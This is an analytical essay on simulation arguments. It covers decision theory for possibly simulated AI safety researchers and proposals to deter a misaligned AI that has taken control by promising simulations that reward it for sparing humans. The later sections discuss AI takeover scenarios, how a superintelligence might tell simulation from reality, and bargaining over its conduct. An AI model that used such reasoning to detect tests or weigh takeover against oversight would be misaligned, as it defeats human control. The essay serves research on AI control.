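Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) reply in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* that discovering we are simulated would change little. People would still have jobs, wars and a changing climate to deal with. A faulty experiment could also lead an unsimulated civilisation to believe that it was simulated, and simulators might want to know what would happen then. Some simulators may suspect that they are simulated, and might even stop simulations whose inhabitants seem unlikely to make the discovery.

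This is a good answer if the simulators are studying ordinary history, but a weaker one if they are studying AI, because the result might depend on a few developers who changed their plans after the discovery. A commenter on *Our Reality* points out that developers in unsimulated civilisations may also believe, wrongly but rationally, that they are simulated, so a simulator would need to know how that belief affects the AI they build. But an experiment that exposed the simulation could produce a much stronger and more widespread belief than philosophical arguments do.

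Greene's argument about experiments doesn't carry over to building AI. Only simulated people can correctly detect a simulation, but unsimulated civilisations build AI too, and the simulator wants to see it happen. Greene's other argument, about running simulations of our own, is more relevant. For example, a computer scientist called Margaret writes a program that runs millions of simulations of her past. To avoid endless nesting, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. When Margaret finishes the program, she has to decide whether to run it, but she doesn't know whether she is the original.

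Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and assigns not running it a value of 0. Let *p* be the chance that she is simulated, given that she decides to run it. The expected value of running it is then (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. If she expects the original Margaret to make the same choice, deciding to run it means that there are probably millions of simulated Margarets, so *p* is close to 1 and the expected value is close to −1. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which the value of an act depends partly on what choosing it would indicate. Causal decision theory, in which only the act's effects count, may give no stable answer, because Margaret's certainty that running the program would kill her should rise and fall with her certainty that she will run it.

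Turchin and colleagues argue that if humanity builds a superintelligence that runs simulations and terminates them once they contain simulations of their own, we are probably in such a simulation and will soon be terminated. They add that the argument is weaker if aliens are simulating us, since aliens may not make decisions the way we do.

One objection to this reasoning is that it would rule out all advanced technology, because all of it uses computing power. Greene replies that even a giant computer proving theorems needs a limited amount, which the simulator could in principle predict, whereas simulations inside simulations could multiply without limit. On this view, an AI that never simulated other civilisations would be much less likely to get us terminated than one that did.

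Refusing to build AI would not make us safe either, if *Our Reality* is right about the simulator. A temporary pause might make the simulator wait, as one commenter suggests. But if it were guaranteed that humans would never build a superintelligence, the simulator would have its answer and could end the simulation.

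## Decisions shared by simulated and original humanity

Suppose an AI safety researcher becomes convinced that she is probably in a simulation that will stop around the time powerful AI arrives. She might conclude that her work doesn't matter, since her world has no long future to protect, and that she should spend the time with her family instead. MacAskill made the milder claim that the case for working on AI safety is much weaker inside a simulation.

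The researcher is probably simulated, but that alone doesn't justify giving up her work. Her decision should also depend on how much the work would achieve if she were the original, and on whether an original researcher is reasoning the same way and about to give up too.

### Tallinn's two replies

Tallinn ended his talk with two reasons to go on acting as if the world were physical. The first is that we "control the results of the simulation". Simulators presumably run one because they care about the results, so our choices can affect their world through what they learn from the simulation.

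In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) calls this kind of reply weak. If the simulators only want to see how civilisations develop, they learn something whatever we do, so the reply gives us no reason to choose one action over another. Their values may oppose ours, in which case we might not want to help them. And if they run very many histories, ours may matter about as much as one answer in a survey of 5,000 people.

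The comparison with a survey is weaker if many simulated people think alike. If 500 of the 5,000 reason the same way, their shared conclusion moves the result by ten percentage points. The other two objections are harder to answer. In the comments on *Our Reality*, Turchin says that if he knew he was simulated for some purpose, all that would matter is what he wanted the simulators to conclude, and he doesn't know what he should want.

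Tallinn's second reason is that some of our copies are in the physical universe, where their actions have lasting consequences. He borrows a remark from the futurist Michael Vassar about a man who thinks he is Napoleon. The man knows that most people who think this are in mental institutions, but he should still behave like Napoleon, because if he is right his actions matter a lot. Tallinn adds that if the universe is deterministic, the originals "have no added choice than to mirror everything we do".

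The Napoleon remark and the point about mirroring are separate arguments. The patients' decisions have no connection to Napoleon's, so the remark relies only on the small chance of being him. It also leaves out the harm the policy does to the patients. If 999 of them delay their recovery by giving orders as if they were Napoleon, that harm has to be weighed against the benefit of one well-run campaign.

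If a simulated person's decisions mirrored the original's, the simulated person would have a reason to act, because the original would do the same. Determinism alone doesn't guarantee this mirroring. Two deterministic people can decide differently if they start out differently, so the simulated person and the original must go through the same reasoning from the same evidence. Mirroring is less common in Tallinn's tree search than he suggests, because the program keeps going back and changing something. Many of the resulting people may have no exact counterpart in the physical universe.

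### Choosing for oneself and for one's twin

Philosophers disagree about whether mirroring is a reason to act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the disagreement with a woman and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both refuse, each gets $1,000. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the one who refuses gets $1,001,000.

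Someone who follows causal decision theory refuses, because she can't affect what her twin does and refusing pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so they each get $1,000. Someone who follows evidential decision theory cooperates, because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, in which a person treats her choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places, and asks which output would have the best results across all of them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the theory as choosing how you would like "all instances of your decision function to behave". The twins run the same procedure, so under this theory they cooperate.

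The evidential and functional theories can recommend different choices when two things go together for some other reason. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner may give up smoking because smoking would be unwelcome evidence that she probably has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion isn't running her decision procedure and her choice makes no difference to whether she has it. The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential reasoners of managing the news, meaning that they act to get good news instead of to bring about good outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right, though not about the case he used.

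That case was Newcomb's problem, in which a woman can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that she would leave the open one. Causal reasoners usually take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies an argument that a causal reasoner can take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation. Suppose she thinks this is 50% likely and wants the real woman to get the money. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, for an expected gain of $499,500.

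This is a small-scale version of Tallinn's first reply, since a simulated choice causes somebody outside the simulation to act. But she knows exactly what the predictor will do with the result, while we don't know what a superintelligence studying us would do with its results.

### One original and 999 copies

Suppose there is one original researcher and 999 simulated copies, who all have the same evidence and reason in the same way. Each loses 1 unit of value by doing the safety work, perhaps because she has less time with her family. The work produces 1,000,000 units if the original does it and none if a copy does. These numbers are illustrative.

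A causal reasoner thinks of herself as one of the 1,000. She has a one in 1,000 chance of being the original, whose work brings a benefit of 1,000,000, so her expected benefit is 1,000, or 999 after subtracting 1 for doing the work. Someone who chooses for all the copies at once is certain to get the 1,000,000 and subtracts 1 for each of the 1,000, which leaves 999,000. Both do the work, although each is 99.9% likely to be simulated.

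| Number of people, including the original | Expected value for one person | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 999,000 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | −0.5 | −1,000,000 |

The total is the expected value for one person multiplied by the number of people, so the two methods always give the same answer about whether to do the work. Both values become negative once the number of people exceeds the ratio of benefit to cost, which is a million here.

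A ratio of a million is not absurd for work that affects the long future. If 10¹⁵ people are still to come, as in the earlier example, lowering the chance of losing that future by one in a billion is worth a million lives. But few people can be confident that their work has even this much effect. Someone with 125,000 copies needs the ratio to be above 125,000.

A further problem with the inference "I am probably simulated, so I should stop" is that the original can make it too. She has the same evidence as the copies, so if they stop for this reason, she does too. The benefit of 1,000,000 is then lost, because it depends on her work alone.

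If a copy received a message that only a simulator could have sent, it would have proof that it was simulated. A causal reasoner would then stop work, and a functional reasoner probably should too, because the copy's decisions mirror the original's only while both have the same evidence. The original never receives such a message, so a policy of working until one arrives spares the copy the effort without changing what the original does.

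### Counting the same copies twice

If the number of copies is uncertain, the two methods can disagree about how much the original's work would have to achieve to be worthwhile. Suppose a fair coin decided whether the simulators made 999 copies of the researcher or none, and she doesn't know how it landed. The work still leaves each person who does it worse off by 1.

If she could choose a policy before the toss, she would expect 500.5 people on average to bear the loss, because there would be either one person or 1,000. The original gets the benefit either way, so the policy is worthwhile only if that benefit exceeds 500.5 times each person's loss. After the toss, the answer depends on her decision theory and on how she assigns probabilities.

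| Method | Benefit needed |
|---|---|
| Causal, with SSA | 2 |
| Causal, with SIA | 500.5 |
| Evidential, with SSA | 500.5 |
| Evidential, with SIA | 999 |

The reference class for SSA here includes only the researcher and her copies. The two middle rows agree with the policy she would have chosen in advance. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) notes that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so we can't tell from people's decisions which pair of theories they hold.

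The method in the last row counts the copies twice. SIA first makes the world with 1,000 people a thousand times as likely as the other, and the evidential reasoner then adds up the losses to all 1,000. If the benefit of the work were 750, she would refuse to do it, even though she would have planned in advance to do it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combinations of this kind, and lists double counting among the standard objections, along with Dutch books (sets of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss). Double counting seems a good enough reason to avoid the combination for someone who wants to carry out the plan she would have made in advance. If the benefit were 1,000,000, all four methods would favour the work.

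Armstrong avoids choosing between SSA and SIA. He gives each world its ordinary probability and asks what identical copies would want all of them to do, which depends on how much they care about one another. In his main example, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. She should pay up to 67p if she cares about her copies' total profit, because tails brings the profit twice, but no more than 50p if she cares about their average profit.

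The same applies to the researcher. If she divides the total in each world by the number of copies there, the work has to achieve only about 2, as in the first row of the table. But when she knows how many copies exist, averaging divides the whole sum by one fixed number, so it can't change whether the sum is positive.

### Copies that count for less or choose differently

A copy's welfare might matter less than the original's. Tomasik suggests that a mind simulated in less detail might count as, for example, a third of a person. If each copy counts for a tenth, the loss in the first example falls from 1,000 to about 101, and the work becomes a mistake at about ten million copies instead of one million. This discount strengthens the case for safety work, because the copies bear nearly all the losses and the original produces all the benefit.

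Tomasik disagrees with people who would discount the copies almost completely on the grounds that the same experience happening a thousand times is hardly worse than its happening once. He cites an argument of Bostrom's. If the universe is infinite, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere already, so if repeats didn't matter, nothing we did could make the world better or worse by causing pleasure or pain.

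Copies may also choose differently, perhaps because the simulators changed something or simulated the researcher's mind too crudely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two people who reason alike to two calculators working on the same sum. Even if one might be faulty, its answer is good evidence of what the other will show. Similarly, an imperfect match between a copy and the original weakens the connection between their choices but doesn't remove it.

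*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of two prisoners whose decisions are 80% correlated, so that one who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. To know how much her choice matters, we also need the probability that he cooperates if she defects, since he might cooperate 80% of the time whatever she does. Cooper and colleagues give both probabilities for a less reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem, which fills the closed box with probability 0.75 if she takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. That difference of 50 percentage points is enough to make taking one box better, with an expected payoff of $750,000 compared with $251,000 for taking both.

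Suppose that if the researcher does the work, each of the other 999 people is some number of percentage points more likely to do it. She still has a one in 1,000 chance of being the original.

| Increase in each other person's chance of doing the work | Expected value of her doing it |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 999,000 |
| 60 points | about 599,800 |
| 10 points | about 100,800 |
| 1 point | about 11,000 |
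| 0 points | 999 |

The bottom row shows the causal reasoner's answer. Someone who rejects the idea of correlated decisions, or who thinks the copies don't match at all, still has a reason to do the work, because she may be the original.

### Counting worlds or counting copies

In the comments on *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov objects to asking which copy you are. He thinks probabilities belong to possible worlds, not to places within them. A world with a thousand copies of your mind is still one world, which the copies shape together, so it shouldn't get a thousand times the weight when you decide what to do.

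On this view, the researcher who is unsure about the coin gives each outcome a weight of one half and adds up the consequences in each. The resulting threshold is 500.5, which matches the policy she would have chosen beforehand. Nesov's rule is therefore compatible with choosing for all the copies, if she counts them as people her choice affects and doesn't also use them to raise the probability of their world.

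Nesov goes further and suggests that most of your copies, even exact simulations, may not matter to your decisions. He compares them to a stranger thinking about you, or somebody writing down a huge number that happens to encode your mind. He thinks the physical world is what he should care about for now. With one original and 999 copies, this raises the value of safety work from 999,000 to 999,999, because only the original's sacrifice counts.

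That is a claim about values, and one can accept his rule about probability without accepting that claim. If we might be among the copies, they must be conscious, and it is then hard to see why their welfare should not matter.

Turchin replies that simulated people have their own interests at stake. If he knew he was in a simulation, the simulation and its owners would be the reality that mattered to him. The owners might switch it off, or delete anyone who came too close to the truth. Breaking out, or negotiating with the owners, could matter more than anything that happens in a physical world where humanity will probably die out anyway.

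The number of copies makes this a serious reply. If each of the 999 could gain about 1,001 by some other course of action, their gains would together equal the 1,000,000 that the original's safety work achieves. They would need to know what that course of action was, however. A copy who is as likely to annoy the owners as to please them has an expected gain of nothing, while the cost of neglecting the original's work stays the same. (Whether promises to future AIs could improve a simulated person's position is a separate question.)

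Another commenter thinks the two sets of stakes rarely conflict, because nobody would bother to simulate us unless our decisions were correlated with those of people who control vast resources. The commenter concludes that we should act as we would want such people to act. Robert Miles similarly says he would follow about the same policy either way. This is reasonable if the simulation is for research, but an entertainer might simulate people whose decisions have no important counterpart anywhere.

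### Good deeds that many copies repeat

So far the alternative to safety work has been a small private benefit. If the alternative is instead helping someone nearby, the copies' good deeds add up. Tomasik uses this to criticise the view that helping people or animals now hardly matters because the far future is so much larger than the present.

He compares two ways to reduce animal suffering. One is to replace lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live short and painful lives. The other is to persuade people that it would be wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems in the distant future. If we have many simulated copies, the gravel helps in every simulation that includes the insects. The campaign helps only where there is a distant future, which usually means only where the campaigner is the original.

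Tomasik estimates the value of far-future work divided by the value of short-term work as

*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

*E*/*N* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the amount an average civilisation's future would contain. It may be below 10⁻³⁰. *F* is the share of that future experience that is in simulations of planets about to start colonising space. Tomasik guesses 10⁻⁶, because perhaps one part in 10,000 goes to ancestor simulations and 1% of those cover the right period. *T* is how many times more a unit of future experience matters than a unit of present experience, since some future minds may feel things far more intensely. He sets it at 10,000. *D* is a discount of one in 1,000 for how hard it is to influence the far future in the direction one wants.

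If nobody runs such simulations, *F* is zero and far-future work comes out 10³¹ times as valuable, but if *F* is 10⁻⁶, the ratio falls to about ten million. A larger future barely changes the latter figure, because it also contains more simulations in which our copies help each other. Tomasik gets the same formula whether he treats himself as one person who is probably simulated or chooses for all his copies together.

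The argument doesn't require confidence that we are simulated. If there is only a 1% chance that simulations are this common, the expected number of copies falls by a factor of 100 and the advantage of far-future work rises to about a billion, which is still far below 10³¹.

On Tomasik's own numbers, far-future work does more good than short-term help, even if *every* future computation simulates planets like ours. *F* can't be more than one, and *T* × *D* is 10, so the ratio can't fall below about 10. Short-term help does more good only if future experience matters less, or is harder to influence, than he assumes. If we set *T* at 1, for example, short-term help does more good when *F* is above one in 1,000. Tomasik says *F* could be close to one or below 10⁻¹⁵, and treats the question as open. His argument shows that an advantage of 10³⁰ is too large to take at face value, but not that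 anyone should give up working on the far future.

### When there may be no original

Turchin also points out that the mirroring argument assumes our civilisation has an original, which may not be true in an exploratory simulation. Without an original, no physical researcher would be going through our reasoning, and the 1,000,000 that the original was supposed to achieve would not exist.

But we don't know that we are in such a simulation, and an unsimulated civilisation would have the same doubt. Tomasik finds that his ratio stays the same even if the simulated people all reason differently from the real ones and from each other, as long as nobody can tell which kind they are. The chance of being real still gives each person a reason to act, as in the bottom row of the table, where the copies' choices don't match at all. But he adds that the possibility of simulations with no original strengthens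 the case for short-term help, because the people in them can help each other and have no counterpart with a long future.

Other civilisations might still reason as we do in some respects. Armstrong extends his theory to people who aren't identical by looking for what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two people's decisions are related that comes true if both of them hold it. Suppose each buyer of the coupon has a 50% chance of liking its colour enough to pay 5p more. The buyers can then assume that they will choose alike only if the price is below 67p or above 72p, where liking the colour wouldn't change their decision.

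The decisions of two species could be linked in a similar way. Their biology and politics would differ, but if the danger of rushing to build AI were great enough, those differences might not affect whether a careful reasoner decided to slow down. If the arguments were nearly balanced, small differences would determine what each species decided, and their decisions would no longer be linked. Armstrong warns that people who aren't identical may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and his theory doesn't settle how they should.

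For a functional reasoner, similar behaviour isn't enough to make two civilisations' decisions shared. Suppose natural selection makes most intelligent species either cautious or reckless. When we act cautiously, we learn that evolution can produce caution, which is good news about other species. But as in the smoking case, a common cause explains the similarity, and our choice doesn't make the others any safer. Only civilisations that go through relevantly similar reasoning would count, and nobody knows how to decide which those are. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that even modelling the twins properly would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

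The amount at stake could be large or negligible. Suppose 1,000 real civilisations were each one percentage point more likely to do the safety work when we did, and each would gain 1,000,000 from it. Our choice would then be associated with an expected gain of ten million, ten times the gain from one civilisation whose choice always matched ours. If the increase in probability were only one in a million, the expected gain would be 1,000. The people who benefited would also be strangers whose idea of a good future might differ from ours.

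Tallinn's first reply works even if there was no original humanity. A simulator that wants to know what other civilisations are like learns something from an invented one. If its inhabitants choose carefully, the simulator might expect more aligned AIs among its neighbours. It might then spend less on weapons and prepare to trade, or it might decide that such neighbours would be easy to attack.

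## Promising to simulate AIs in order to influence them

An AI that has just escaped human control, like the people it escaped from, would be living through a moment that later civilisations have reason to simulate, and it might not be able to tell whether it was in a simulation. Some writers want to use this doubt to protect people. Humanity would promise that, if it ever builds an aligned superintelligence, it will simulate misaligned AIs at the moment they take power and reward those that leave people alive. A misaligned AI that really had taken power would then have a selfish reason to spare us.

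### Nelson's promise and anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson made an early version of this proposal in 2007, on a mailing list and then in blog posts that include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In his main example, Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds a powerful AI. Alice would build a friendly one, and Bob would try to but would accidentally build one that cares only about its own reward. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's AI, show the copy exactly what Bob's AI would have seen if he had won, and cut off the copy's reward unless it treats people well.

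If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is real or the copy. Nelson assigns a payoff of 1 to taking everything and 0.999 to taking control but leaving people reasonably free. Taking everything has a payoff of 0 if the AI is the copy, so the AI does better to leave people reasonably free if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is the copy.

This AI judges hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that would produce its observations, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. The program for the copy's world may be longer, because it has to pick out an AI inside a simulation. The promise still works if that program is less than about ten bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

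The philosopher Adam Elga had already applied similar reasoning to a human villain in a 2004 paper, in which Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate whose captors will torture him unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't actually surrender, and accepted that people would dismiss the argument, but thought an AI might not.

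Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". The EA Forum defines this as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this promise. It relies mainly on reward, whereas Nelson's version relied on punishment.

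A humanity that has solved alignment and spread through space uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether it is simulated before it has rewritten its code, gets at best a server to run on.

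The AI has to bind itself early because it would have no reason to do so once it knew it was real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes a similar problem for two AI agents that watch a simulation of their game before playing it. Once they have seen the simulation, the agents know they are in reality, so they no longer expect their choice to affect their opponent's. An AI that had already rewritten its code would keep its commitment even after colonising so much of space that being in a simulation seemed unlikely.

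Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. The AI would only have to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it predicted during training what would earn a good rating, so it wouldn't have to work out what is good for humanity.

An AI that cares only about its own survival might accept stricter terms. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

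These simulations need not contain conscious people. Matolcsi would prefer the humans in them to be actors from outside or to have no experiences, and would otherwise give them a happy afterlife. If the plan worked as he prefers, it would do little to raise the chance that *we* are simulated.

### What sparing people costs

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is in one of these simulations, *R* the reward it gets for sparing people if it is, and *c* what it gives up by sparing them if it is real. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity should spare people if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If the reward is ten planets and sparing people means giving up one, *p* has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

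The AI may have to give up much less than a planet. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, it could leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth. It would lose 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a post by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post argues that the small amount isn't enough to make an AI give up the light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't give you that just because he can afford it.

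The promise is meant to give the AI a reason to leave Earth its sunlight. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of the sun's output. The expected reward is then a billionth of the sun's output, more than twice the sunlight it would give up.

An AI could lose far more from delay. The fastest way to start expanding through space might be to turn the whole Earth into factories, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

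| What the AI gives up | Reward needed if *p* is 10% | Reward needed if *p* is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4 billionths of the sun's output | 1/2,200 of the sun's output |
| One planet | 9 planets | 1 million planets |
| One year of expansion | 27 galaxies | 3 million galaxies |

A one-in-a-million chance is therefore enough only if sparing people hardly slows the AI down. Matolcsi thinks the delay might be that small, because a sensible AI would want to think for a while before launching probes it couldn't call back, and it could build its factories on Mars. He also expects that enough people would contribute to give the AI one ten-millionth of the reachable universe. On Ord's estimate, that is about 1,500 galaxies, which would make up for a year's delay if *p* were above 0.2%.

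### Whether anyone would keep the promise

People are making this promise while they are afraid of AI, but those who would have to keep it will already have survived and may see no point in giving away ten planets. Matolcsi worries that he will come to think this way himself, and describes his commitment as his present self yelling at his future self.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai doubts that yelling will work, comparing it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore once grown up. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Wei Dai answers that giving up a small fraction seems easy to us because extra money soon stops being useful, but people who want to fill the universe with as much good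 as possible would mind giving up even one planet.

Only some of the survivors would have to keep the promise, though, and it may not need to be binding. Turchin notes that the AI won't know whether humans keep their word either, and might put the chance at 50%. If that reduces the odds that it is in one of these simulations from 1:1 to 1:2, *p* is still 33%, well above the required 9%. The AI cares about what successful civilisations usually do, and promises made now are evidence about that. Matolcsi gives this as his main reason for writing the post. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) had already addressed a non-friendly AI directly and offered it reasons not to exterminate humanity.

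Promising too much is also risky. One commenter thinks people should commit only to considering the plan carefully later, because bargaining with unseen superintelligences could be dangerous. Nelson's "Open Promise" had a similar purpose. People would build a friendly AI, ask it which promise would have helped most in the past, and keep that promise if it was ethical and took no more than about one hundred-thousandth of their resources.

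### Whether the number of simulations matters

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and a 10% chance that humanity succeeds. If humanity succeeds, there is a 10% chance that it keeps its promise, running 1,000 simulations and offering ten planets in each.

Under SIA, the AI compares an expected ten simulated takeovers with 0.9 real ones, so *p* is 92% and it spares people. Under SSA, if only AIs in its position are in the reference class and there is just one universe, the number of simulations doesn't affect *p*. The AI compares a 1% chance of simulated takeovers with a 90% chance of a real one, so *p* is 1.1%. If it considers only its own case, an offer of ten planets is not enough to make it spare people. But it would accept if humanity ran a single simulation and offered all 10,000 planets in it.

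Soares and several other commenters therefore think that the simulations are a distraction, and that the total amount that humans give the AI is what matters. An AI that cares about the world outside doesn't mind how many copies of itself there are, while one that cares about its copies' experiences might treat the plan as a threat and ignore it, knowing that humans would have no reason to threaten an AI that never gives in. Matolcsi answers that he is offering rewards, and that even an uncooperative AI gets a server. The ten planets are a reward, but if an AI only wants to survive, giving it a 75% chance of being switched off is much closer to a threat.

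He agrees that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner. But the first AI to take over might not reason ideally. Dividing the same reward among a million simulations takes few extra resources, and it might sway an AI that just counts how many of its copies are simulated.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, points out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. Suppose humanity has a one in 1,000 chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, which gives an expected number of 1,000. If the AI wins, it needs to run only about 100,000 simulations of its own early life to make human-run simulations 1% of the expected total.

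This would reassure an AI that ignores small probabilities. It shouldn't affect a paperclip maximizer that weighs the stakes, since its choice wouldn't change the number of paperclips in simulations run by its own future self. The maximizer would still compare the planet it loses if it is real with the planets it gains in the human-run simulations. An AI that wants to survive is harder to bargain with. It could conquer the universe and then grant eternal life to all its simulated copies, and Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how to reason about this.

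Bushnaq also argues more generally that simulations can't improve humanity's bargaining position. If humans have only a small chance of winning, they can expect only a similarly small share of the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees but thinks that one hundred-millionth of the expected resources would probably be enough to keep people alive.

### Whether a superintelligence could tell the difference

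Some AI researchers have suggested a simpler plan, which is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The supplement describes several ways an AI could recognise reality. The real world is large enough to explain where the AI came from, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws of physics are simple, whereas those of a simulated environment look more like the rules of a video game with an AI added. The real world also reacts intelligently. If the AI made a superhumanly clever stock trade, a billion intelligent trades might follow within a day, and an AI company could hardly fake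 them.

These are good arguments against a simulation run by a company with today's computers, but much weaker ones against a civilisation that controls many galaxies, which could produce a billion intelligent trades or set aside a real planet and let life evolve there. Matolcsi suggests doing that if computer simulations aren't convincing enough. The simulators could also interfere with the AI's senses, or even its thinking, though he isn't sure this would be ethical.

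According to the supplement, a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond its apparent universe, but it has no reason to expect them to care what happens to humans. So the disagreement with Matolcsi is mostly about the simulators' motives.

An AI could also ignore a good offer. Nelson suggests that it might have a built-in assumption that its world is real, have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation, or destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Even an AI that accepted the offer might use nuclear weapons if that gave it a better chance of taking over, and Matolcsi concedes that the prospect of losing a few planets wouldn't stop it.

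### Paying for us in particular

Soares's main objection is that the survivors may have too few resources to save us. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history constantly splits into branches. A person who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of surviving doesn't have to think it survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. The outcome may already be almost fixed, and the person may not know which way.

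Suppose we are doomed unless 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all go our way. Humanity then survives in one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Everything the survivors own, weighted by that fraction, is worth less than a single star.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors could come from branches that split off 200 years ago rather than today, or from any civilisation similar enough to make the same kind of promise. Soares answers that civilisations less closely related to ours are more numerous, but they also have many more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

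Greenblatt also thinks one in 2⁷⁵ is far too low. Suppose Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A tiny quantum change around his conception could have prevented his birth, so an equally tiny change could have produced another person as useful. Humanity should then survive in at least about one branch in ten billion. Soares accepts that 75 quantum events could easily be enough over several decades, because they would change who was born, but he is less sure about the last few years.

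Even Greenblatt's figure leaves little to bargain with. One ten-billionth of the reachable universe is about one and a half galaxies on Ord's estimate, which is enough to cover a great many planets but not a year's delay.

Soares had also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to reward. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and most of the AIs the survivors could imagine would never have existed. Matolcsi answers that they can simulate a representative sample of the AIs humans might build, without having to find ours. Each goal would then be about as common among the AIs they reward as among the real ones. If the survivors give more than the real AIs give up, an AI with any of these goals does better on average by sparing people. The two discussed this privately while negotiating the terms of a bet, and Soares then conceded that his argument had been "straightforwardly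 incorrect".

Soares still expects the future to be strange rather than good. If aliens are willing to pay for us, they don't need a simulation, because they could simply tell the AI that they will buy the humans, or stored copies of their minds. The highest bidder might be kind, but might also want human minds for some purpose we would hate. Some commenters suggest that many species could in effect insure one another against their own AIs. Soares thinks the premiums would be high, because if alignment is too hard for us, it is probably too hard for most of the others.

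### Simulators who would reward the opposite

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI inclined to take remote possibilities seriously would also have to consider an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans. If the two possibilities were equally likely and had equal stakes, they would cancel out.

Rewards that only partly cancel can still reverse the calculation about sunlight. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a reward for sparing people, and a six-in-ten-million chance of an equal reward for killing them. The difference is four in ten million. If each reward is a thousandth of the sun's output, the expected gain from sparing people is 4 ten-billionths of that output, which is less than the 4.5 ten-billionths the AI would give up by leaving them their sunlight.

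Simulators who only want to observe what an AI does are less of a problem. They have no reason to reward either choice, and might avoid doing so in case it changed the AI's behaviour. They make any reward less likely, but they don't change the balance between the two rewards, however common they are.

Matolcsi thinks friendly simulators are by far the most obvious possibility, because a civilisation that narrowly escaped its own AI would have a clear motive to reward AIs that spare people. This motive does seem easier to imagine than a wish to reward extermination. But the argument is stronger when *p* is several per cent than when it is one in a million, because strange motives for rewarding extermination are hard to rule out at such low probabilities.

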